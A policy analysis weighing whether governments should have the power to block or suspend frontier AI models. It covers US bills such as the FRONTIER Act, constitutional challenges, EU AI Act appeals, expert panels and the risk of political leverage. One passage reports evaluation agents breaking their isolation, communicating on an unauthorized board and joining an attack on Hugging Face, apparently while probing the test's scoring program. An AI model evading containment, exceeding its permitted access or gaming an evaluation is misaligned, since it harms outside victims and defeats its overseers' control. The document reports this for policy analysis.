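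For a $100 billion disaster, the same wait would cost about $56 billion, while clearing all 73 safe models would save only about $11 billion. A judge should therefore decide first when the harm is near the legal threshold and the evidence is doubtful, while an official should act first when the possible harm is enormous. Because no statute could sort cases that neatly in advance, the compromise in Anthropic's June framework would be more workable. Under it, an emergency order expires unless a court upholds it. With a limit of, say, 14 days, the order would protect the public immediately and Northwick would wait at most two weeks for a court's decision.

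Compensation could also reduce the harm from mistakes. On 1 December Congress passed a law on federal permits for projects such as power plants. Under the law, according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*, an agency that revokes a permit to prevent urgent harm must prove in court that the danger was "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". If the agency fails, the owner gets the permit back and is reimbursed for legal fees and the costs of the delay. An owner who proves bad faith also receives 25 to 50 percent of its development and construction costs.

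The FRONTIER Act provides no compensation for a mistaken block. Paying Northwick's full losses might discourage officials from acting on a real danger, particularly if the money came from their department's budget. Paying only when officials acted in bad faith would deter abuse without punishing honest errors.

### The constitutional claims

A blocked developer would probably argue that the government took its property without a fair procedure and silenced speech. Anthropic raised both kinds of claim and several others against the Pentagon, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*.

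The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that officials could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. Courts applying the case weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that a better one would avoid, and how much the government needs to act quickly or cheaply.

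Northwick would lose weeks of sales and perhaps some customers for good. It would point out that even good tests produce many false alarms, and that a hearing before the order would catch some of them. The government would reply that a hearing is useless if the utility's pumps have already stopped. The government has strong precedents, including a 1908 Supreme Court decision that let Chicago seize, without first giving the owner a hearing, poultry that inspectors thought was rotten.

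The harder question is how long the developer can be made to wait for a hearing after the block. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but ruled against the state because the trainer wasn't guaranteed a prompt hearing before his suspension ended. Nine years later, it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a bank president whom regulators had suspended. A grand jury had already charged him with a crime, so a body outside the agency had found reason to suspect him.

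An IVO's referral could give the Secretary similar outside support. She may act without one, but her order would then be easier to challenge. The 30-day hearing would probably withstand a court challenge in either case, because Congress has set a firm deadline and Northwick can see the evidence. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind the president's order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon.

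The speech claim could threaten the timetable more. A **prior restraint** is an order that blocks speech or publication beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts nearly always reject it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that a censor must act quickly, go to court itself and prove its case there. If this test applied to AI models, a 40-day wait for a judge would almost certainly fail it. The AEGIS draft would do much better because it requires the government to go to court first.

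It is unclear whether the test applies. Northwick would argue that millions of people have a right to receive the essays and answers Lantern writes for them. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that export licensing of a mathematician's encryption code was a prior restraint, but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government would say it is restricting what Lantern can do to a water utility, regardless of any opinion Lantern expresses. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide.

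The scope of the order would probably matter a great deal. If the Secretary only required Northwick to block requests involving industrial control systems, she could plausibly say she was regulating a dangerous function. If she blocked Lantern for everyone, she would have to explain why she had also stopped people from using it for other purposes, such as writing letters to the newspaper.

### Appeals in the European Union

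Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives model developers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how and when it can appeal. It must also give the developer at least ten working days to comment beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. In that case, it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The Commission can also choose to hold a structured dialogue before a measure, which gives the developer another chance to correct mistakes.

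Northwick could then ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the measure, within two months and ten days of the Commission's notification. Northwick could argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its authority. Either side could appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The Commission and Northwick are likely to dispute first whether the company can sue before it is fined. EU courts hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects, and Article 93 uses the word "requests", so the Commission could argue that Northwick must wait for a fine. The judges would probably reject this argument because it would force the company to disobey in order to get a hearing.

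On technical questions, European judges look for a manifest (obvious) error. They also check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. This test seems slightly more demanding than the American one, but it still leaves scientific judgments mainly to the Commission. The Court has wider power over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase based on its own assessment.

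As in Washington, Northwick's best arguments might be legal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not bind the courts. The courts would therefore have the last word on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. LawAI favors a broad reading based on the law's purpose, and the Court of Justice considers purpose as well as wording. A developer could reply that purpose can't extend the Act to models nobody has put on the European market.

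Suing doesn't suspend the measure, but the president of the General Court can suspend it if the developer has a plausible case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has more at stake than the public. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable unless they threaten the company's survival, which a developer with €20 billion in turnover would struggle to show.

Pfizer's challenge to the EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, took more than three years. It sued in January 1999, failed to get the ban suspended that June, and lost the case in September 2002. The General Court now has an expedited procedure, but a frontier model might be obsolete long before even a fast ruling. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers can't go to court at first, but courts must then act quickly, so this route could be quicker overall.

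### When officials ignore a finding

All these appeals protect developers from mistaken blocks. The public may be at greater risk if the Secretary rejects a correct finding, perhaps because her government wants to use the model.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges normally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, since the agency has to choose how to spend its limited staff and money. They can review such a decision if Congress has set guidelines for when the agency must act, and they might also be able to if the agency has abandoned its duties altogether.

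The FRONTIER Act says the Secretary "may" issue an order, and it sets no guidelines for when she must. If she ignored a referral about Lantern, a lawsuit would almost certainly fail. The IVO would struggle to show that her refusal had injured it, and a family living near the water utility could show only a risk it shared with millions of others. State attorneys general who had signed up for referrals would at least know about the warning, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that two states lacked standing to sue the federal government for arresting too few immigrants.

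European law has a similar weakness. Anyone directly affected can sue an EU institution for failing to act, but only if it had a duty to act. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

Officials have good reason to keep this freedom, because competitors would sue to force a block if they could, and an official with three urgent referrals has to be able to deal with the worst one first. Congress could preserve that freedom and still require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a week, give her reasons, and send a copy to the responsible committees. A judge could then order her to answer, without telling her what to decide. The bill currently requires her twice-yearly report to Congress to cover the orders she issues, but not the referrals she turns down.

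### Scientific panels in drug regulation

When the evidence on a drug is disputed, the FDA, the American drug regulator, can put the question to an advisory committee of outside scientists, a step the FRONTIER Act lacks. The FDA checks the members for conflicts of interest. The committee usually meets in public, hears from both the company and the agency's staff, and votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. A company in a scientific dispute with the agency can also ask for a panel to review it, though the agency may refuse.

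The emergency contraceptive Plan B shows what can happen when officials reject such advice. In December 2003 two FDA committees, in a joint vote, favored letting women buy the drug without a prescription by 23 to 4. In May 2004 the agency refused, citing a lack of data on girls under 16. Congress's auditors later found the decision unusual, partly because the officials who would normally have signed the refusal disagreed with it. In 2009 a federal judge, Edward Korman, ruled that political pressure had shaped the agency's handling of the drug and sent the question back to the agency.

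By 2011 the FDA was ready to remove the age limit, but President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency. Judge Korman found her decision arbitrary in April 2013, and that June the FDA approved the drug for sale without an age limit.

The scientists' vote didn't stop either administration, but it left a public record that Korman could use to compare the officials' reasons with the evidence and the FDA's usual practice. A judge who would otherwise defer to an agency on technical questions can be much more skeptical when the agency has departed from its own experts. But the dispute took nine years, and a review that slow would be useless for an AI model.

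Under the FRONTIER Act, expert panels advise only on IVOs' licenses. Congress could have them advise on disputed orders too, with a panel of three or five specialists reporting within the 30 days before the Secretary rules. Panel members would need access to confidential evidence and could not have a stake in Northwick or its competitors, so Congress might have to borrow some of them from universities or UK AISI.

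The panel should answer only questions that evidence can settle, such as whether the attack would work against a real utility and whether Northwick's filters would stop it. The Secretary would still decide whether the public should accept the remaining risk. If she rejected the panel's answers, she should have to give technical reasons of her own, as EU officials must when they depart from their scientific advisers' opinions.

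## Should governments have this power, and what would it reach?

The main reason to let governments block AI models is that a developer keeps most of the profit from a risky release, while the public bears most of the harm. The most serious objection is that officials who can stop a company's product can use the threat to get other things from the company. A well-drafted law can reduce that danger, but it can't do much to extend the power's reach. An order can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

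### The case for the power

Suppose Northwick needs two more months to finish its safety work on Lantern. Releasing the model now would earn Northwick an extra $300 million and save its customers $100 million, but would add a 0.5 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, which exceeds the $400 million total benefit. But if Northwick is worth $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Northwick's expected gain from releasing early is therefore $200 million, and even careful and honest managers might do it.

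Competition adds to the pressure, since a rival might release first and take Northwick's customers. A company can still withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, but it can also reverse that decision. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, objects that developers can leave the US government's voluntary testing whenever they like, which he says nobody would tolerate in other industries whose products can endanger the public. He also thinks CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to test models systematically, even if every developer cooperates.

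Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he didn't ask for such a power sooner because, in 2023 and 2024, it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported laws that mainly required disclosure. He thinks the model Mythos changed this. Anthropic's summary of its proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says Mythos found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now wants the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

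On 16 September 2026, after the summer's escapes, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government. They called the developers' recent promises of openness a step forward, but wrote that the companies decide how far such promises go. The letter doesn't mention a power to block a model. But a company that would rather pay a fine than meet a standard has little reason to comply unless somebody can eventually block its product.

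### Could officials use the power as leverage?

A month before the government restricted Fable 5, Loesel (2026) warned in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a government that controls a developer's access to revenue could extract concessions. Loesel, who works for the free-market James Madison Institute, expects the demands to grow. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where algorithm registration began as a light requirement that applied after launch. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety.

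The American bills are narrower than the Chinese rules. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could not lawfully block Lantern for its opinions. Published reasons, equal treatment of comparable models and early access to a judge would also make abuse harder.

But an official can threaten a company without signing an order. Suppose the Secretary tells Northwick privately that she is worried about Lantern, and mentions in the same call that she dislikes its answers about immigration. Northwick knows a provisional order could cost it 45 days of sales, so it might change the answers, and no judge would hear of it. Congress could require officials to record and later disclose every request to delay or alter a release. That would expose some of this pressure, but no law could remove it completely while the power exists.

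Companies already face the same pressure without a blocking statute. The government used export controls against Fable 5 while the voluntary testing that Loesel prefers was in place. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5 and asks whether officials would have restricted it after a similar phone call. He thinks the White House already has a veto over releases. Even the libertarian Cato Institute concluded from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that the country needed a policy framework with clear guidance.

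The risk of political leverage is therefore a strong argument for limiting the executive, but a weaker one for leaving the law as it is. A new law would help only if it also closed the routes the executive can already use. The FRONTIER Act would close them only for actions based on an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Testing, delay and competition

Lyons, of the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that anyone can certify a language model as safe, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute has similar doubts. In a May 2026 newsletter that Encode republished, Chilson says there are limits to what laboratory work can reveal about a general-purpose technology, and that government approval would create a false sense of security.

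Better drafting can't make models predictable, so this objection is serious for any law that requires proof of safety before release. It matters less under a law that leaves a model on the market until someone finds a specific danger. Lantern's assessor doesn't have to predict everything the model might do in order to show that the model can attack a water utility. The false sense of security comes mainly from certificates, which such a law would not need. Sexton, who wants approval before release, accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact" and wants testing to continue afterwards.

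The Trump administration has mainly objected to the effect on innovation. In January 2025, the president revoked a Biden-era order that made developers share safety test results. According to Loesel, Trump said the requirement threatened to slow innovation and cede the country's lead to China. In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that future models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", but the executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government restricted Fable 5, which suggests that the administration objects more to a formal approval process than to stopping a model.

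How long a review would delay a model depends heavily on how the review is designed. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then. If a new model stays among the best for six months, even the 60 days that the American AI Security Act could allow for a review would use up a third of that time.

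A deadline can shorten the wait, but even a shorter wait can do harm because utilities may need Lantern to repair their own software. The best solution is to let defenders use Lantern during the review. Sexton recommends giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and making any block temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

Lyons also argues that big companies can absorb the costs of approval much more easily than startups. He recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, and suggests that established companies may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face similar accusations and that critics would call its warnings a marketing ploy.

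Thresholds can address much of this objection. The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require annual compliance audits only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The thresholds for hiring an IVO are much higher. But no outside body has to check the companies that are exempt.

### Harm before release

A model can do harm long before customers get it, so a block at release may come too late. It may run programs and use other computers during training, employees may rely on it for months before launch, and thieves can copy its weights as soon as they exist.

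The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's incident report dates to 11–13 July, began during a test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation". METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

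Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A ban on releasing the model would have made no difference, because OpenAI had not released it. An order against internal use would have helped only if an official had known about the danger before OpenAI did.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control, starting when they have good reason to believe one has happened. If OpenAI had reported at the deadline, the government would have received the report on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. By then, an order could only have prevented a second attack, and only if the Secretary had found an imminent catastrophic risk.

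In its letter, the coalition asks for more examination of models before companies deploy them, both internally and externally. That would be a sensible check before thousands of engineers start using a model, but it might not have prevented this attack, which happened during an evaluation. Somebody has to run a dangerous model to learn what it can do, so carefully inspecting the test environment would probably have helped more here than a rule about deployment.

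A block that covers only release could make internal risks harder to see. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in the same newsletter that many of the most worrying risks come from use inside the companies. She says barriers to release would lengthen the period when a company has an advanced model that the public and independent experts can't examine. Giving an assessor a right of access to the model during that period would address much of her concern.

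The FRONTIER Act goes further than most proposals here. Its emergency orders can restrict development and internal use, and an IVO's duties expressly cover risks from internal use. Companies large enough to need a compliance audit would also normally have to send the Under Secretary for AI Security a summary of those risks every three months. But the companies would write these summaries themselves, and only the very largest developers would have an IVO to check them.

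The bill also has a gap for models that a developer is only storing. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "storage", but the Secretary may suspend or restrict only development, deployment and internal use, and only when one of those activities creates the risk. Suppose Northwick has stopped using Lantern but keeps its weights on a badly protected server. The Secretary could make better security a condition of using Lantern again, but the bill gives her no clear power to make Northwick protect the weights while the model is out of use.

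### Copies and foreign models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A later order could make Northwick take Lantern's files off its website, but it couldn't delete the copies, so a block has to come before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights can count as a substantial modification that requires a public report on the model's risks. But the developer may publish that report with the weights, so the Secretary might have no time to act.

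An emergency order would cover altered versions of a blocked model, including compressed or merged ones, and later models trained largely on it. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. The order probably wouldn't bind someone who downloaded Lantern last year and runs it independently of them, even though it covers the model.

The table shows how an order against Northwick would work in several cases, assuming that it restricts both deployment and internal use.

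| Case | Would the order reach it? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Northwick's engineers use Lantern | Yes | Harm done before the order |
| Northwick sells a compressed version of Lantern | Yes, unless the order exempts it | Copies that customers already hold and run independently |
| Northwick trains a new model largely on Lantern's answers | Yes, if it develops the model after receiving the order | Models it developed earlier, unless the Secretary names them |
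| A cloud company knowingly helps Northwick sell Lantern | Yes | A company that hosts a downloaded copy independently |
| A rival trains a model on Lantern's answers without Northwick's help | Probably not | The rival's model, unless the Secretary can issue a separate order |
| A stranger runs downloaded weights | Probably not | Every independent copy |

The Secretary could issue a separate order against the rival only if the rival had itself trained a model above the bill's computing threshold. That threshold may become less useful as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take such advances into account, but allows her only to raise the threshold. Congress should let her lower it too, so that the law can still cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

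Foreign developers are also difficult to reach. The FRONTIER Act covers companies that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, which probably includes a Chinese company selling its model to Americans. American officials could fine the company and perhaps stop its American partners from helping it. But if it had no assets or staff in the United States, they could do little to stop it from serving the rest of the world or publishing its weights.

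A separate House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. This could protect federal offices from a flawed or compromised model, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a private company.

When attackers can turn to a foreign model, the value of a block depends on how far that model trails the blocked one. If Lantern is six months ahead of anything attackers can download, a block could give utilities up to six months to repair the weaknesses Lantern can find. A lead of only a few weeks would give them very little time.

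Governments can also prepare for models they cannot block. Anthropic's framework recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new disease outbreaks and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. These measures would help wherever the dangerous model came from, but some would take years to build. Anthropic admits that it has less to offer against models that escape human control.

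### What the alternatives would add

Lyons prefers lawsuits to approval in advance. Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would make it easier to sue over hacking by AI agents, the AI Agent Accountability Act in the Senate and the CLAIM Act in the House. Liability works well in a case like Hugging Face, where there is an identifiable victim and a developer that can afford to pay. It would not correct Northwick's incentive to release Lantern early, because the company's expected loss is $100 million even if victims can take everything it owns.

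Compulsory insurance could correct that incentive in principle. If Northwick had to insure against the whole $100 billion loss, a fair premium for the extra risk would be $500 million, and releasing Lantern early would no longer be profitable. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model and charge less for better safeguards.

It is hard to find an insurer with enough money to cover the losses and enough data to set the price. The shared insurance scheme for American nuclear operators under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides only about $16 billion for an accident. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to use in calculating a premium. If the law required full cover and no insurer would sell it, Northwick could not release Lantern. Private insurers would then have blocked the model without a public finding or an appeal.

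Disclosure is cheaper than blocking and much less open to abuse, since a company can publish its test results without asking for permission. It also gives assessors, customers and courts evidence they would otherwise lack. Amodei says Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois for this reason, but he no longer thinks they are enough. If Northwick published an honest report showing that Lantern could disable a water utility, the utility could prepare, but neither it nor its customers could stop the release.

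Many supporters of incident reporting and liability rules also want governments to have the power to block models. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for all three, with the blocking power reserved for catastrophically risky models. Anthropic's framework would also leave developers open to lawsuits under state law even if they complied with federal rules. Keeping liability alongside a blocking power makes sense because an assessor may miss a danger, and a company that has passed an assessment should still have a reason to look for one.

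Staged release probably offers the most protection for the least disruption. Lyons praises Anthropic for first giving Mythos to a small coalition, including Amazon and Google, so that its members could improve cyber defenses. Toner would have liked CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to have early access too, so that it could coordinate the defense of critical infrastructure. She suggests that giving regulators an advisory role could be better than giving them a veto. Trump's June order moves in this direction by letting developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

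When staged release is voluntary, the company decides who gets access and when the next stage begins. A month after Lyons cited Mythos as an example of responsible restraint, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Anthropic considered the model's safeguards strong, but the government soon disagreed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could impose a staged release when the danger was imminent, by blocking general sales while exempting particular customers. She would have to choose those customers carefully, because a small water utility with two engineers may never appear on a list of trusted users. It would remain exposed until its software suppliers had found the weaknesses and its engineers had installed the fixes.
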